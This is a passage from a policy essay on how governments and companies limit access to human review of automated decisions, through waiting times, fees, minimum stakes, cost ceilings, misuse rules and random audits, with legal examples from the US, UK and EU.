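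The limit in AB 1609 was originally stricter. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticized an earlier version's limit of five minutes, with no more than ten minutes on hold in total, as too rigid. By April, the California Assembly's *AB 1609* (2026) analysis described a 15-minute, good-faith duty. The objection has some force, because the number of callers can double after a storm or a software failure, and a company that staffed for the worst hour of the year would have idle employees most of the time. Allowing an appointment instead is sensible, since the customer no longer has to wait on the line and knows when the call will come.

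But AB 1609 mainly secures human contact, and the agent may have no power to change a decision. The same limit would also make little sense for a benefit review, where the reviewer needs 45 minutes with the file before having anything useful to say. For a human decision, the law should measure the time until somebody with authority decides, because an office could meet a target for answering calls by hiring people just to pick up the phone.

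A maximum waiting time also needs a consequence for exceeding it. The Vermont court's order included an effective one, because the government would have had to pay claimants interim benefits after each missed deadline. This gives an office a reason to hire staff before it misses a deadline, and claimants don't have to sue.

### Stopping the harm while people wait

In *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, do Nascimento proposes a "safe-hold rule". When an AI system sends an important case to a human, any harmful consequences should normally pause until that person has looked at it. Under this rule, a citizen should not lose a benefit or miss a legal deadline because of the system's uncertainty. He allows exceptions for emergencies that threaten public safety.

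His proposal addresses a problem with systems that decide the easy cases themselves and pass the doubtful ones to staff, which doesn't arise with review on request. If 80% of people get an answer in seconds, the average wait looks excellent, even if the other 20% now wait longer than everyone did before. Do Nascimento expects the slow group to include people with irregular incomes, unusual documents or complicated households, who already have the most trouble with public offices. He proposes publishing the wait that one person in ten exceeds and the age of the oldest case, and setting a maximum age at which the office must add staff, change what it sends to humans or stop the automation.

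*Goldberg* protected welfare payments until a hearing. A pause while someone waits for a human decision goes further because it can also cover deadlines and penalties. If a driver disputed a fine, it would not double during the wait, which removes one of the main dangers of long waits in small cases. The pause costs the state little, since the driver must still pay a valid fine.

Like *Goldberg*, the rule does little for a first-time applicant such as the woman with two jobs, unless it comes with a provisional payment. A pause can also shift the danger to someone else. If software flags a taxi driver for assaulting a passenger, the company can't reasonably let him keep working until a reviewer is free. It should suspend him and have a person review the case the same day. If the reviewer clears him, the company could pay him for the lost shift.

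### Whether people freely choose the machine

A long wait for a human decision can also undermine a person's consent to a machine decision. In Vos's example, an injured person who can't go two years without damages may have to accept the machine's decision.

A less pressured version of the choice already exists in American arbitration, where a private arbitrator settles a dispute instead of a court. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association launched its *AI Arbitrator* for two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone, after training it on more than 1,500 construction awards. Mayer Brown (2025) quotes the association's assurance that "no one can force you to do it".

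The parties first check the AI's summaries of their submissions and then its analysis of the case. A human arbitrator reviews that analysis, considers the parties' comments and issues the award. *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) describes the AI's output as a draft award subject to review. This draft becomes a human decision only if the arbitrator also goes back to the contract and the invoices. The parties' corrections make an unnoticed mistake less likely, but both parties would need to read the summaries carefully.

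The association says the service costs 35% to 45% less and resolves cases 20% to 25% faster. If an ordinary arbitration took 20 weeks, this one would take 15 or 16. A building firm that prefers an ordinary arbitrator would wait about a month longer and pay more, which is a real burden but unlikely to threaten its survival. Such firms can also hire lawyers to advise them on the choice.

So far they have mostly chosen human arbitrators. The AI arbitrator had not issued any awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found that lawyers liked the idea but that many didn't want to be the first to try it. Four months is a short trial, and a service that both sides must agree to use will start slowly. Still, the low uptake suggests that when the wait for a human is tolerable, a moderate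 saving is not enough to make people switch quickly to an AI.

The benefits office would probably see a very different result if it offered a machine's answer at once and a human's in 31 weeks. Most people who had lost £90 a week would take the machine's answer, and the office might conclude that they liked having a machine decide. It might then cut its reviewers from five to four, which would lengthen the queue and lead even more people to choose the machine's answer.

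A human decision will always take somewhat longer, because a person needs time to read the file. Someone who accepts a machine's answer to avoid a two-week wait has probably chosen freely, unless they can't afford to wait, for example because rent is due that week. The choice is less clearly free when the file sits unopened for nearly all of the wait. The office could find out what applicants want by offering a random group of them a human decision within a few days and counting how many still choose the machine.

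## Fees, minimum stakes and cost ceilings

An office can ration human decisions by money instead of time. It can charge a fee to everyone who asks, refuse disputes below a minimum stake, or stop once the cost of human decisions reaches a ceiling. People who propose a "cost threshold" may mean any of these, but each excludes different people. A fee excludes people who can't pay it or don't think their claim is worth it, and a minimum stake excludes everyone with a small claim, however strong. A ceiling on each case excludes people whose cases take a long time, while a ceiling on the year's spending excludes people who ask late in the year.

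### What a £100 fee does

Suppose the housing office charges £100 for a human review. Anna disputes £200 of rent help and has a 40% chance of winning, so her claim is worth £80 on average. That is less than the fee, so she gives up. Ben has only a 5% chance of winning, but he disputes £5,000, so his claim is worth £250 on average and he pays.

The fee has deterred Anna but not Ben, although her case is stronger. Before paying, people multiply the sum in dispute by their chance of getting it. Anna's chance is eight times as good as Ben's, but his claim is 25 times as large, so his expected gain is about three times hers. A flat fee therefore filters cases more by the amount at stake than by their merit.

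Suppose there are 100 tenants like Anna and 100 like Ben. If review is free, all 200 ask and 45 win, a success rate of 22.5%. With the fee, only the 100 like Ben ask and five win, so the office's workload halves but the success rate falls to 5%. A manager who saw only the success rate might conclude that people were still wasting reviewers' time and double the fee to £200, which would not deter Ben either.

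Refunding the fee to people who win would bring Anna back, but the fee would then deter no one. Anna would have a 40% chance of gaining £200 and a 60% chance of losing £100, which leaves her £20 ahead on average. Ben would ask too, because the refund raises the average value of his request from £150 to £155, so all 200 tenants would ask again.

The table shows how good a claim must be before it is worth paying £100 to pursue it.

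| Sum in dispute | Chance needed without refunds | Chance needed if winners get a refund |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | Never worth paying | 67% |
| £200 | 50% | 33% |
| £1,000 | 10% | 9% |
| £5,000 | 2% | Just under 2% |

Refunds make a large difference to small claims and almost none to large ones. They are worth having for Anna's sake, but they don't solve the problem of weak requests over large sums.

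These calculations also assume that tenants know their chances, have £100 to spare and are willing to risk it. Even with a refundable fee, Anna is more likely to lose her £100 than to get it back. A tenant who is behind on her rent may sensibly decide not to risk the money, and if she does pay, she has to manage without it until a caseworker decides.

A fee proportional to the claim would screen requests better. At 5% of the sum in dispute, Anna would pay £10 and Ben £250. Asking would then be worthwhile only if the chance of winning was above 5%, whatever the amount, so Anna would ask and Ben would have nothing to gain. But the people with the most to lose would pay the most.

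In *Kreuz v. Poland* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights considered a court fee equal to the average annual salary in Poland. A businessman who wanted to build a car wash in Płock had sued the municipality for damages over its handling of his planning application. The Polish courts based the fee on the size of his claim, and it was this high even after they had reduced it. They refused to exempt him, partly because they thought a businessman should have set money aside for litigation. The European Court accepted that courts may charge fees, but said that the amount had to be judged in light of the person's ability to pay and the stage of the case. It found that this fee impaired the essence of his right of access to a court, since he had to abandon the claim before any judge had considered it.

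### The employment tribunal fees

Britain tried charging fees in its employment tribunals, which had been free. From July 2013, a worker had to pay a total of £390 to take a simple claim, such as one for unpaid wages, to a hearing, and £1,200 for a claim of unfair dismissal or discrimination. The government wanted users to pay part of the tribunals' costs, and hoped to discourage weak claims and encourage settlements.

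Claims fell by about two-thirds after the fees came in and stayed at the lower level. The trade union UNISON challenged the fees, and in 2017 the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled them unlawful. In *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor*, Lord Reed noted that the share of claims that succeeded was consistently lower after the fees came in, and the share that failed was consistently higher. If the fees had mainly deterred weak claims, a larger share of the remaining ones should have succeeded.

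We would expect this pattern if many of the missing claimants were like Anna. It is not conclusive, because in 2014 the government also began requiring workers to contact a conciliation service before making a claim. If employers settled the strongest cases at that stage, the success rate of the rest would have fallen even without fees. Still, the government had no evidence that its fees had deterred the right people, and these figures did not provide any.

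The court accepted that tribunals could charge fees, but held that the fees had to be realistically affordable. A family on a low or middle income could not afford a fee if paying it meant giving up ordinary and reasonable spending.

Lord Reed added that even an affordable fee can prevent access to justice by making a claim pointless. He thought no sensible person would pay £390 to pursue £500 without being virtually certain of winning, recovering the fee and receiving the award. Tribunals could order a losing employer to reimburse the fee, but research for the government in 2013 found that only about half of successful claimants received any of their award before taking enforcement action. The housing office could make refunds much more reliable because it would already hold the money.

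The fees also gave employers a reason to delay offering a settlement if they suspected that a former employee couldn't raise £1,200. A housing office that charged for a review might feel less pressure to fix its software, since many of the people it wrongly refused would never request one. After the ruling, the government abolished the fees and refunded those already paid, and within a year claims by individuals had more than doubled.

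### A fee for a second human

The US Supreme Court was more tolerant of fees in *Ortwein v. Schwab* (1973). Oregon charged $25, nearly $200 in today's money, to take a welfare decision to an appeals court. Recipients whose payments had been reduced said they could not afford the fee. The Court held, by five votes to four, that Oregon did not have to waive it for them. Two years earlier, the Court had required Connecticut to let poor people seek a divorce without paying court fees, but it considered an increase in welfare payments less important constitutionally. It also accepted that the fee helped fund the courts.

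The recipients had, however, already been able to put their case to an official at a free hearing. Oregon was charging them for access to a second human decision-maker, whereas a fee for review of a machine's refusal is a charge for access to the first. *Ortwein* is therefore a reasonable precedent for charging people to appeal against a caseworker's decision, but a poor one for charging the woman with two jobs to reach a caseworker at all.

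European data-protection law instead allows a fee only for requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. Under that rule, neither Anna nor Ben would have to pay, since a 5% chance of success is poor but hardly a sign of abuse.

### Minimum stakes

A minimum stake is simpler to run than a fee because nobody has to collect or refund money. American Medicare has used one for decades. In 2026, a patient in traditional Medicare needs at least $200 in dispute to get a hearing before an administrative law judge, and $1,960 to go on to federal court. Both figures rise with medical prices. A patient whose claim is too small for a hearing can still ask the company that processes Medicare's claims to reconsider, and then ask an independent contractor to review the case.

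The minimum claim for a hearing was $100 when the Gray Panthers, a campaign group for older Americans, challenged it. In *Gray Panthers v. Schweiker* (1980), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government had to give people a fair procedure even when their claims were small. Patients needed notices that explained a refusal clearly enough for them to answer it, and some real chance to do so. In a second ruling in 1983, the court accepted that a telephone conversation could be enough for most of these disputes, but required a meeting in person where the result depended on whether someone was telling the truth.

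This is a good model for small disputes with a housing office. A caseworker could settle most of them by telephone while looking at the payslips on screen, and meet in person with the few people the office accuses of lying.

The argument for excluding small claims altogether is that correcting a mistake can cost more than the sum in dispute. The right threshold depends on how often requests for review are justified. In the earlier example, a review costs £30, corrects 80% of wrong refusals and mistakenly overturns 5% of right ones. If a mistake in either direction costs the sum in dispute and one request in ten is justified, a review is worthwhile only for claims above about £860. If half are justified, the threshold falls to £80.

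The correct minimum stake can vary, even within one office. Better software would justify a higher minimum because fewer refusals would be wrong. A fault that affected thousands of tenants would justify a lower one, just when the office was busiest.

These figures give every pound equal weight, which poor tenants would dispute. A sum of £150 is a quarter of a month's income for someone living on £600 a month, but a twentieth for someone on £3,000. The next table shows how the minimum changes if a pound wrongly withheld from a tenant counts twice as much as a pound the office pays by mistake.

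| Share of requests that are justified | Both mistakes count equally | Wrongful refusals count double |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | £857 | £261 |
| One in two | £80 | £39 |

Counting the tenant's loss double seems modest, since the loss may lead to arrears and late fees. A legislature that set a minimum stake of £800 for efficiency would therefore be judging how much poor people's losses matter, perhaps without noticing.

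The size of a claim can also be hard to measure. If the software wrongly cuts someone's help by £12 a week, she loses £192 in sixteen weeks and £624 in a year. An office with a £200 minimum could exclude her at sixteen weeks by counting only what she had already lost. A fair rule would count what she stands to lose until the office next reviews her case.

Repeated errors are a more serious objection. In the earlier example, a fault took £15 from each of 20,000 tenants. With a £200 minimum, no caseworker would see any of these cases, so the fault might never be discovered. The office would also have little reason to look for it, because errors below the minimum would save it money and bring no complaints it had to answer.

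Medicare partly deals with this by letting people combine claims. A patient can add together disputes about similar or related services, and several patients can join their claims if the claims raise the same issues of law and fact. In the housing office, fourteen tenants who had each lost £15 would together have £210 in dispute, which is enough for a review.

However, the tenants would first have to find one another, and few would do that for £15. The office can find them easily by searching its records for the same adjustment. A minimum stake would be much easier to defend if the office had to check a random sample of the small cases and, when it found a fault, correct it for everyone affected without waiting for them to ask.

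### A ceiling in hours and pounds

People know in advance whether they can have a human decision if the limit is a fee or a minimum stake, but under a cost ceiling it depends on what the decision would cost the office.

The ceiling could apply to a whole year. Suppose an office receives 10,000 review requests a year, each costing £30, and sets aside £250,000. If requests arrive evenly from April, the money runs out at the end of January, and about 1,700 people who ask in February and March get no review. An annual ceiling is the hardest limit to justify, because it turns people away for asking late in the year, even though their cases are no weaker than anyone else's.

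A ceiling for each request avoids this. Britain has one in its freedom-of-information law, which lets people ask public bodies for the information they hold. A central government department may refuse a request if finding the information would cost more than £600, and for most other public bodies the limit is £450. The 2004 regulations price staff time at £25 an hour whoever does the work, so the limits amount to 24 and 18 hours. Higher wages therefore don't reduce the number of hours a public body has to spend.

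Time spent locating and extracting the information counts towards the limit, but time spent deciding what to black out doesn't. The public body must offer reasonable help to someone whose request is too large, often by suggesting a narrower one. It can also add up the costs of similar requests from the same person, or from people campaigning together, if they arrive within 60 working days of each other.

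These rules let an outsider check the calculation. A body that claims a search would take 30 hours has to explain its estimate, and the Information Commissioner can reject it. But a body with badly organised files needs longer to search them, so it can refuse requests more easily.

The same would happen with human decisions. If the housing office's software kept no clear record of how it calculated income, a caseworker would need longer to find the late payment, and the office could reach its ceiling sooner. A sensible ceiling would exclude time the office needed only because of its poor records or obscure software.

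The limit would also be hard to set. A normal review takes 45 minutes, so a limit of 18 hours would hardly ever stop one. A limit of one hour would save money, but mostly by excluding people with several jobs, irregular pay or a long medical history. Those are probably the people whose cases the software most often gets wrong. Some of them could narrow their request, as the woman could by asking the caseworker to look only at the month with two payments. Someone whose whole claim depends on how a chronic illness has changed over three years can't do that.

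### Colorado's "commercially reasonable" review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, limits the cost of human review without setting a figure. When software has materially influenced a decision that goes against someone, the organisation must, on request, give them an opportunity for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services and benefits.

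Its definition of meaningful review requires a reviewer with the authority to approve, change or override the decision, and the training to review it. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available and not simply default to the system's output. They must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. Such a review is close to a full human decision, though the definition doesn't mention time.

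The act also sets a minimum stake, but in words rather than as a figure. It excludes "low-stakes or routine" decisions, such as ordinary scheduling, that do not materially influence whether someone gets a covered service or on what terms. A reduction in a service counts only if it is material. The act also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. If that exclusion covers refusals for suspected fraud, it leaves out some of the decisions for which people most need a human.

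Colorado's law covers non-profits and companies of any size. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) contrasts this with California, where the rules on automated decisions apply only to businesses that meet certain thresholds for revenue or their use of personal data. In Colorado, a landlord with six flats must therefore rely on the term "commercially reasonable" for protection.

The legislature left the attorney general to clarify the phrase. The Colorado Department of Law's *ADMT Chatbot Act Rulemaking* (2026), a draft from August, listed seven factors and said that none was decisive by itself:

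- the type of review the case needs;
- how much harm the decision does;
- whether the harm is reversible;
- how much a look at the evidence would add;
- the organisation's size and capacity;
- the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review;
- whether qualified reviewers are available.

Under the draft, an organisation that refused a review had to prove with specific evidence that the review was not commercially reasonable. If the decision was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, the draft presumed a review was reasonable. The organisation could rebut this only by showing that a review was technically or financially impossible, or could not change the outcome.

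In one of the draft's examples, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease because its software wrongly holds past rental violations against her. A reviewer must consider her evidence that an investigation cleared her, because housing is a basic need and the software never had that information. In another example, software refuses a shopper's application for a store credit card at the checkout. The reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was too low, but does not have to look at the evidence behind the score.

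As the two examples show, the draft would sensibly match the effort to the stakes. But the reviewer of the credit card application has only checked a machine, without making a decision about the shopper. If the credit score rested on somebody else's debt, the review would confirm the mistake. The review also seems to fall short of the act, which requires a reviewer to consider the primary evidence available.

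Putting the burden of proof on the organisation is the draft's best feature. A company can't just say that reviews are expensive, and it would struggle to call a cost equivalent to £30 unreasonable when somebody may lose her home. But one of the factors is easy to abuse, because a company that never trains reviewers can say that none are available. The test is also cumbersome, since weighing seven factors and collecting evidence for a refusal could easily take longer than a 45-minute review. A company would do better to settle the question once for each type of decision.

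The attorney general revised the draft in October and adopted rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, reports that they were still not final in early December. They require an organisation to acknowledge a request for human review within ten days and complete the review within 45, and they provide that AI "may not assist" in it. The August draft contained the same limits and also required organisations to suspend the decision during the review where possible. A legal commentary that Staney links to describes a "commercial reasonableness roadmap" for human review, so the adopted rules also give guidance on cost.

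According to Staney, the adopted rules also presume that an AI score influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. An employer can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided had considered substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. Time therefore helps determine whether the law applies at all, although the act's definition of review omits it. The law still covers an employer whose recruiter approves a ranked list in a minute.

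Business and consumer groups criticized the rules from opposite sides in October. In comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that the section on human review was more prescriptive than the act, which he said requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. But the act also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the system. Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, or else a grace period or staged deadlines.

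Crenshaw's complaint about costs is stronger. He pointed out that the attorney general's department had provided no quantitative analysis of what the rules would cost businesses. Anyone could have requested a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposed rules' publication, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, but five days is a short time to notice them. When a right depends on what is commercially reasonable, somebody ought to estimate how many people will request a review and how long each review will take. Without those estimates, companies and regulators have little basis for judging what is reasonable.

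The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step but objected to provisions that organisations could use to evade their duties. Its counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of the rules would let organisations "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

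The way Colorado enforces the act partly supports that worry. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary, says it gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give an organisation 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem, if possible, before taking action. A tenant whose landlord says that a review would cost too much can complain, but she can't ask a court to order one under this act. In most cases the landlord's own view of what is reasonable will probably be final.

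For now, even the attorney general can't enforce the law. The National Law Review reports that the AI company xAI challenged Colorado's earlier AI law, and that a federal court suspended enforcement on 27 April 2026 at the joint request of xAI and the attorney general. Staney says the suspension covers the new law and will last until two weeks after the judge rules. The duty to offer human review begins in January, but it may be some time before anyone has to defend a refusal.

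Britain's 18-hour limit is easy to check, but it is the same whether or not someone could lose her home. Colorado's standard can take such harm into account, but it is hard to predict and depends on a busy regulator. A legislature could combine the two by requiring every organisation to spend up to a fixed number of hours on a review, and allowing it to refuse further work only if the extra cost is out of proportion to the harm.

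### Whether paying creates two classes of citizen

In *Analog Privilege* (2024), the legal scholar Maroussia Levesque describes how powerful people avoid AI systems and get personal treatment instead. A fee for a human decision could similarly let people with money deal with caseworkers while everyone else deals with software.

Access to human review has also been unequal where there was no fee. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a programme, cross-check, that gave posts by selected users, including celebrities and politicians, extra human review before removing them. In 2022 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, found that these reviews took more than five days on average and that the posts usually stayed up in the meantime. The selected users thus had both a human decision and interim protection, while Meta could remove ordinary users' posts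 at once.

The best argument for a paid route is that it can help people who don't pay. Suppose the benefits office keeps its free review, with a 31-week wait, and adds a £100 review within two weeks. Since a review costs the office £30, each fee pays for that person's review and two more from the free queue. If the office used the money to hire reviewers, everyone would wait less.

But the office would then have a reason to keep the free queue slow, because nobody would pay £100 to avoid a wait of three weeks. It would also lose its most effective critics. People who can afford £100 are often those who know how to write to a newspaper or a member of parliament, and they have less reason to complain about the software once they can pay to avoid it. This is a serious problem in a public service, where applicants have nowhere else to go, but it matters less with a shop's credit card.

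The tribunals in *UNISON* offered waivers to poor people, as defenders of fees usually propose, but the court still held the fees unlawful. The waiver scheme counted savings as well as income, so a worker who had just lost her job could be refused a waiver because of the money she was relying on until she found another. The court also considered families with incomes just above the limits, who could pay the fees only by going without ordinary things.

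Fee waivers work especially badly in benefits cases. The woman with two jobs was refused benefits because the software overstated her income. If the office uses the same figure to decide whether she must pay the fee, it will refuse her the waiver too, and she will have to pay £100 to have the mistake corrected.

Fee waivers also cost money to run. Suppose 10,000 people ask for a review, and nine in ten qualify for a waiver. The remaining 1,000 pay £100 each, which brings in £100,000. If an official paid £40 an hour spends fifteen minutes checking each person's means, the checks also cost £100,000. The fee then raises nothing overall, and all 10,000 people have another form to fill in. Some who would have qualified will give up, and they may well be those who found the original application difficult.

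The office could avoid the checks by exempting everyone who applies for a means-tested benefit, but then it would charge almost no one. A fee makes more sense where most people who ask for a human decision can afford it and have a lot at stake, as when a property company disputes a £5,000 licence charge. Even there, refunding those who win would cost the office little and stop it from profiting from its own mistakes.

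## Limits aimed at misuse, and rules that combine several limits

Fees, minimum stakes and queues affect everyone who asks for a human decision, including people with good cases. A rule against misuse applies only to people who abuse the procedure or bring very weak claims, so in principle it would not affect Anna. But somebody has to decide who those people are, and a mistake can deny someone the procedure that would have corrected it.

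### Complaints to online platforms

The largest such rule is in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain, free of charge, when a platform removes a post or suspends an account. The platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

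This guarantees less than a human decision, because a supervisor does not have to open each complaint. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed 39.1% of the original decisions, at least in part. Spending even one minute on each complaint would have occupied about 1,000 full-time reviewers. In January 2026 the Commission received a parliamentary question about how it enforces the ban on purely automated complaint decisions (European Parliament, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, 2026).

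Under Article 23, a platform must warn anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" complaints and then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. It must assess each case separately, considering how many unfounded complaints the person made, what share of the total they were, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended.

Maynard counts 1.65 million of these suspensions in the half-year, including 1.52 million at YouTube, or more than 8,000 a day. YouTube decided only 7.0 million complaints in the same period, fewer than five for each suspension, and many of those must have come from people it never suspended. So either YouTube suspends people after very few bad complaints, or it counts complaints and suspensions in different ways. It also reversed only 9.6% of the decisions that users challenged, compared with 46.2% at TikTok. The low rate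 may mean that YouTube's first decisions are good, or that it reviews them less carefully, in which case it will also label too many complaints unfounded.

The platform judges whether someone has misused the complaint system, although it also made the decisions they are complaining about. This judgment can apparently be automated, since Article 23 doesn't repeat Article 20's ban on purely automated decisions. The GDPR might still require a human if the suspension affects the person significantly enough. Someone wrongly found to have misused the system can take the original removal to an outside dispute body under Article 21, or to court. But the act's list of decisions open to complaint doesn't clearly include the suspension of complaints, so the suspension may stay in place until it expires.

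There are eleven of these outside bodies, and the user chooses among them. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that all are free to users, and that the platform pays whether it wins or loses but doesn't have to follow the decision. The Commission's first draft differed, drawing on a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, who found that outside review made platforms' decisions more accurate when complainants paid a noticeable fee and got it back if they won. The final act allows only a nominal fee, and competition has removed even that, because a body that charges loses users to one that doesn't. An Irish body announced a €5 fee but never charged it, and Hungary abolished its fee of about €10 in March 2026.

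Sullivan and colleagues, who work with a group of platforms on the system, argue that it now encourages quantity instead of quality. There is little sign so far of an overwhelming number of disputes. Maynard counts 14,989 in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided.

Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision, but so few people go this far that the figure doesn't show that platforms' own reviews are usually wrong. Some platforms also lose by default. In most disputes about suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to hand over the disputed content, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). A user may therefore win without anyone checking whether the account broke the rules. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, lists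 fees and the exchange of case information among five problem areas.

### Charging those who file for others

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, is free for consumers but charges professional representatives who file many cases. Since April 2025, claims-management companies, law firms and similar businesses have paid £250 for each case after their first ten in a year. They get £175 back if the complaint succeeds. If it fails or the representative withdraws it, the financial firm pays the ombudsman £475 instead of £650 (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2025). Since April 2026, most representatives have paid only when a case closes, and an annual allowance of £2,000 has replaced the ten free cases.

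Before the Financial Ombudsman Service began charging professional representatives, they could submit thousands of badly prepared cases for free and abandon them later. Its one-year review, *Charging professional representatives*, found that represented cases fell from 85,230 to 7,117, excluding disputes about car-finance commission. The share that representatives abandoned fell from 19% to 1%, and the share that the ombudsman upheld rose from 25% to 37%.

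The opposite happened in the employment tribunals, where claims became less successful after fees came in. The difference is probably that a company with thousands of cases knows its odds and can spread the risk, whereas a worker with one claim can't. Only 43 representatives paid anything, and another 443 stayed within their free allowance.

The ombudsman concludes that access to justice has not suffered. It points out that almost 22,000 more consumers came to it directly, and that people from poorer social groups made up a larger share of its users in surveys. But the number of represented cases fell by about 78,000. If the uphold rates applied to every case, wins by represented consumers would have fallen from about 21,000 in the year before the fee to 2,600 in the year after, and wins by consumers who came directly from about 55,000 to 53,000. In total, about 20,000 fewer people would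 have won. The estimate is crude, because many of the later cases were still open and the mix of complaints may have changed for other reasons. Still, a higher success rate among far fewer cases doesn't show that people with good cases continued to bring them.

Representatives told the ombudsman that they had often dropped lower-value cases, and a calculation shows why. Suppose a company keeps a quarter of what it wins. A successful £400 claim earns it £100, or £25 after the reduced fee, while an unsuccessful one costs it £250. To break even, it needs a 91% chance of winning a £400 claim, but only a 21% chance of winning a £4,000 claim. The fee makes representatives choose cases more carefully, but it also discourages small claims more than large ones.

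One advantage of this fee is that nobody has to decide whether a request is abusive. A computer can safely count a company's cases and send the bill, because a wrong bill doesn't stop the consumer from getting a decision. But the fee doesn't affect people who write their own complaints with a chatbot, and they may become the larger source of weak requests.

### Deposits for weak claims

Employment tribunals in Britain can instead single out weak claims. Under *The Employment Tribunals (Constitution and Rules of Procedure) Regulations 2013* (2013), a tribunal that thought an allegation had "little reasonable prospect of success" could require the person making it to pay a deposit before continuing. New rules took effect in January 2025 but largely restate the old ones (Guss and Jackson, 2025).

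The tribunal can order a deposit of up to £1,000 for each allegation, but it must first ask what the person can afford. In the Employment Tribunal's *Mr D Jackson v easyJet Airline Company Limited* (2026), the judge ordered deposits of £150 each. People who win get their money back. If they lose for substantially the reasons the judge gave for ordering the deposit, the money normally goes to the other side, and they may have to pay further costs.

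Deposits can also restrain the stronger party. A tribunal ordered the minicab company Addison Lee to pay a separate deposit for each of more than 300 claimants before it could continue with weak arguments against them. The appeal judge upheld the order, noting that the tribunal had formed only a summary view and had not conducted "anything like a trial" (ICLR).

Here a judge, not the opponent or a machine, decides that a claim looks weak. The claimant can appeal, or can prove the judge wrong by paying and then winning. The Employment Appeal Tribunal revoked one order from May 2024 because the indirect discrimination claim clearly had some prospect of success.

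The danger is that a claimant will miss the deadline. In the Employment Tribunal case *Mr W Russell v UK Direct Business Solutions Ltd*, the claimant said the deposit orders had gone to his junk folder. He hadn't asked for more time, and the claims covered by the orders ended automatically, though another claim went on to a hearing.

Deposits make sense where a hearing would take days and a judge can spot a weak claim in an hour. They are much less useful for a 45-minute benefit review, because a caseworker who has read enough of the file to call the case weak has already done most of the review and might as well decide the case.

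### Vexatious requests for information

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets a public body refuse a vexatious request. In *Dransfield*, the Upper Tribunal (2012) said this means a manifestly unjustified, inappropriate or improper use of the procedure. It considered the burden on the public body, the requester's motive, the value of the request and any harassment of staff. The label applies to the request, not the person, so someone who has sent many abusive requests can still send a proper one.

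The public body makes the first judgement, and the act doesn't require a human to make it. But the requester can usually ask for an internal review and then complain to the Information Commissioner free of charge. Either side can then appeal to a tribunal. The body therefore lacks the final say that a platform often has over what counts as misuse.

A benefits office could copy most of this, but it should have a person apply the label. Otherwise, the software that wrongly refused someone could also label their complaint abusive. The office should also limit the label to repeated requests about the same decision, because a claimant who has sent six hopeless letters about last year's refusal may still have a good case when the software stops this year's payment.

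### Checking the system without waiting for complaints

An office can reduce requests by finding its own mistakes. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, argue that the law requires American agencies to measure how often an AI system is wrong before relying on it to award or stop benefits. They doubt that individual appeals do much to make a system more accurate.

Their best example is Michigan, which used software to accuse nearly 40,000 people of unemployment-benefit fraud and was wrong 93% of the time. In the federal lawsuit, the judges wouldn't let the victims sue as a group because their circumstances differed. Only four continued, and they lost their case against the agency's supervisors, partly over the exact wording of the notices. A state court did find that using the untested system had violated Michigan's constitution, but testing the software beforehand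 would have spared most of the victims.

Missouri made the opposite mistake by keeping its human process for food aid but employing too few people to run it. Applicants could hardly get the compulsory interview, and the state then denied them aid for missing it. A right to a human decision wouldn't have helped them, because they were already waiting to speak to a person.

To show that agencies can run such tests, Ho and colleagues describe how the US tax authority has measured the accuracy of its telephone advice since the 1980s. In 1989 it tried software that guided its staff through questions to ask taxpayers, and accuracy seemed to improve by 21%. Auditors then found that nobody had checked whether the staff used the software properly, or at all. An office could make the same mistake if it tests its software and its caseworkers separately.

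Checking a random sample of decisions is cheap. Suppose the national benefits office has caseworkers re-examine 1,000 of its 200,000 refusals each year, chosen at random. At 45 minutes each, this costs £30,000. If 10% of the sample are wrong, the error rate across all refusals is probably between 8% and 12%. A fault that affects 1,000 people would appear in the sample about five times, and the chance of missing it completely is less than 1%. The office could then correct the fault for everyone, including people who would never have complained.

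But a fault that affects only 20 people has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the sample. Each claimant has a one-in-200 chance of having her file re-examined, and she can't raise that chance even if she knows the office is wrong. She also gets no opportunity to explain herself, and nobody has to answer her. Sampling can reduce the need for individual review but can't replace it.

### Five designs compared

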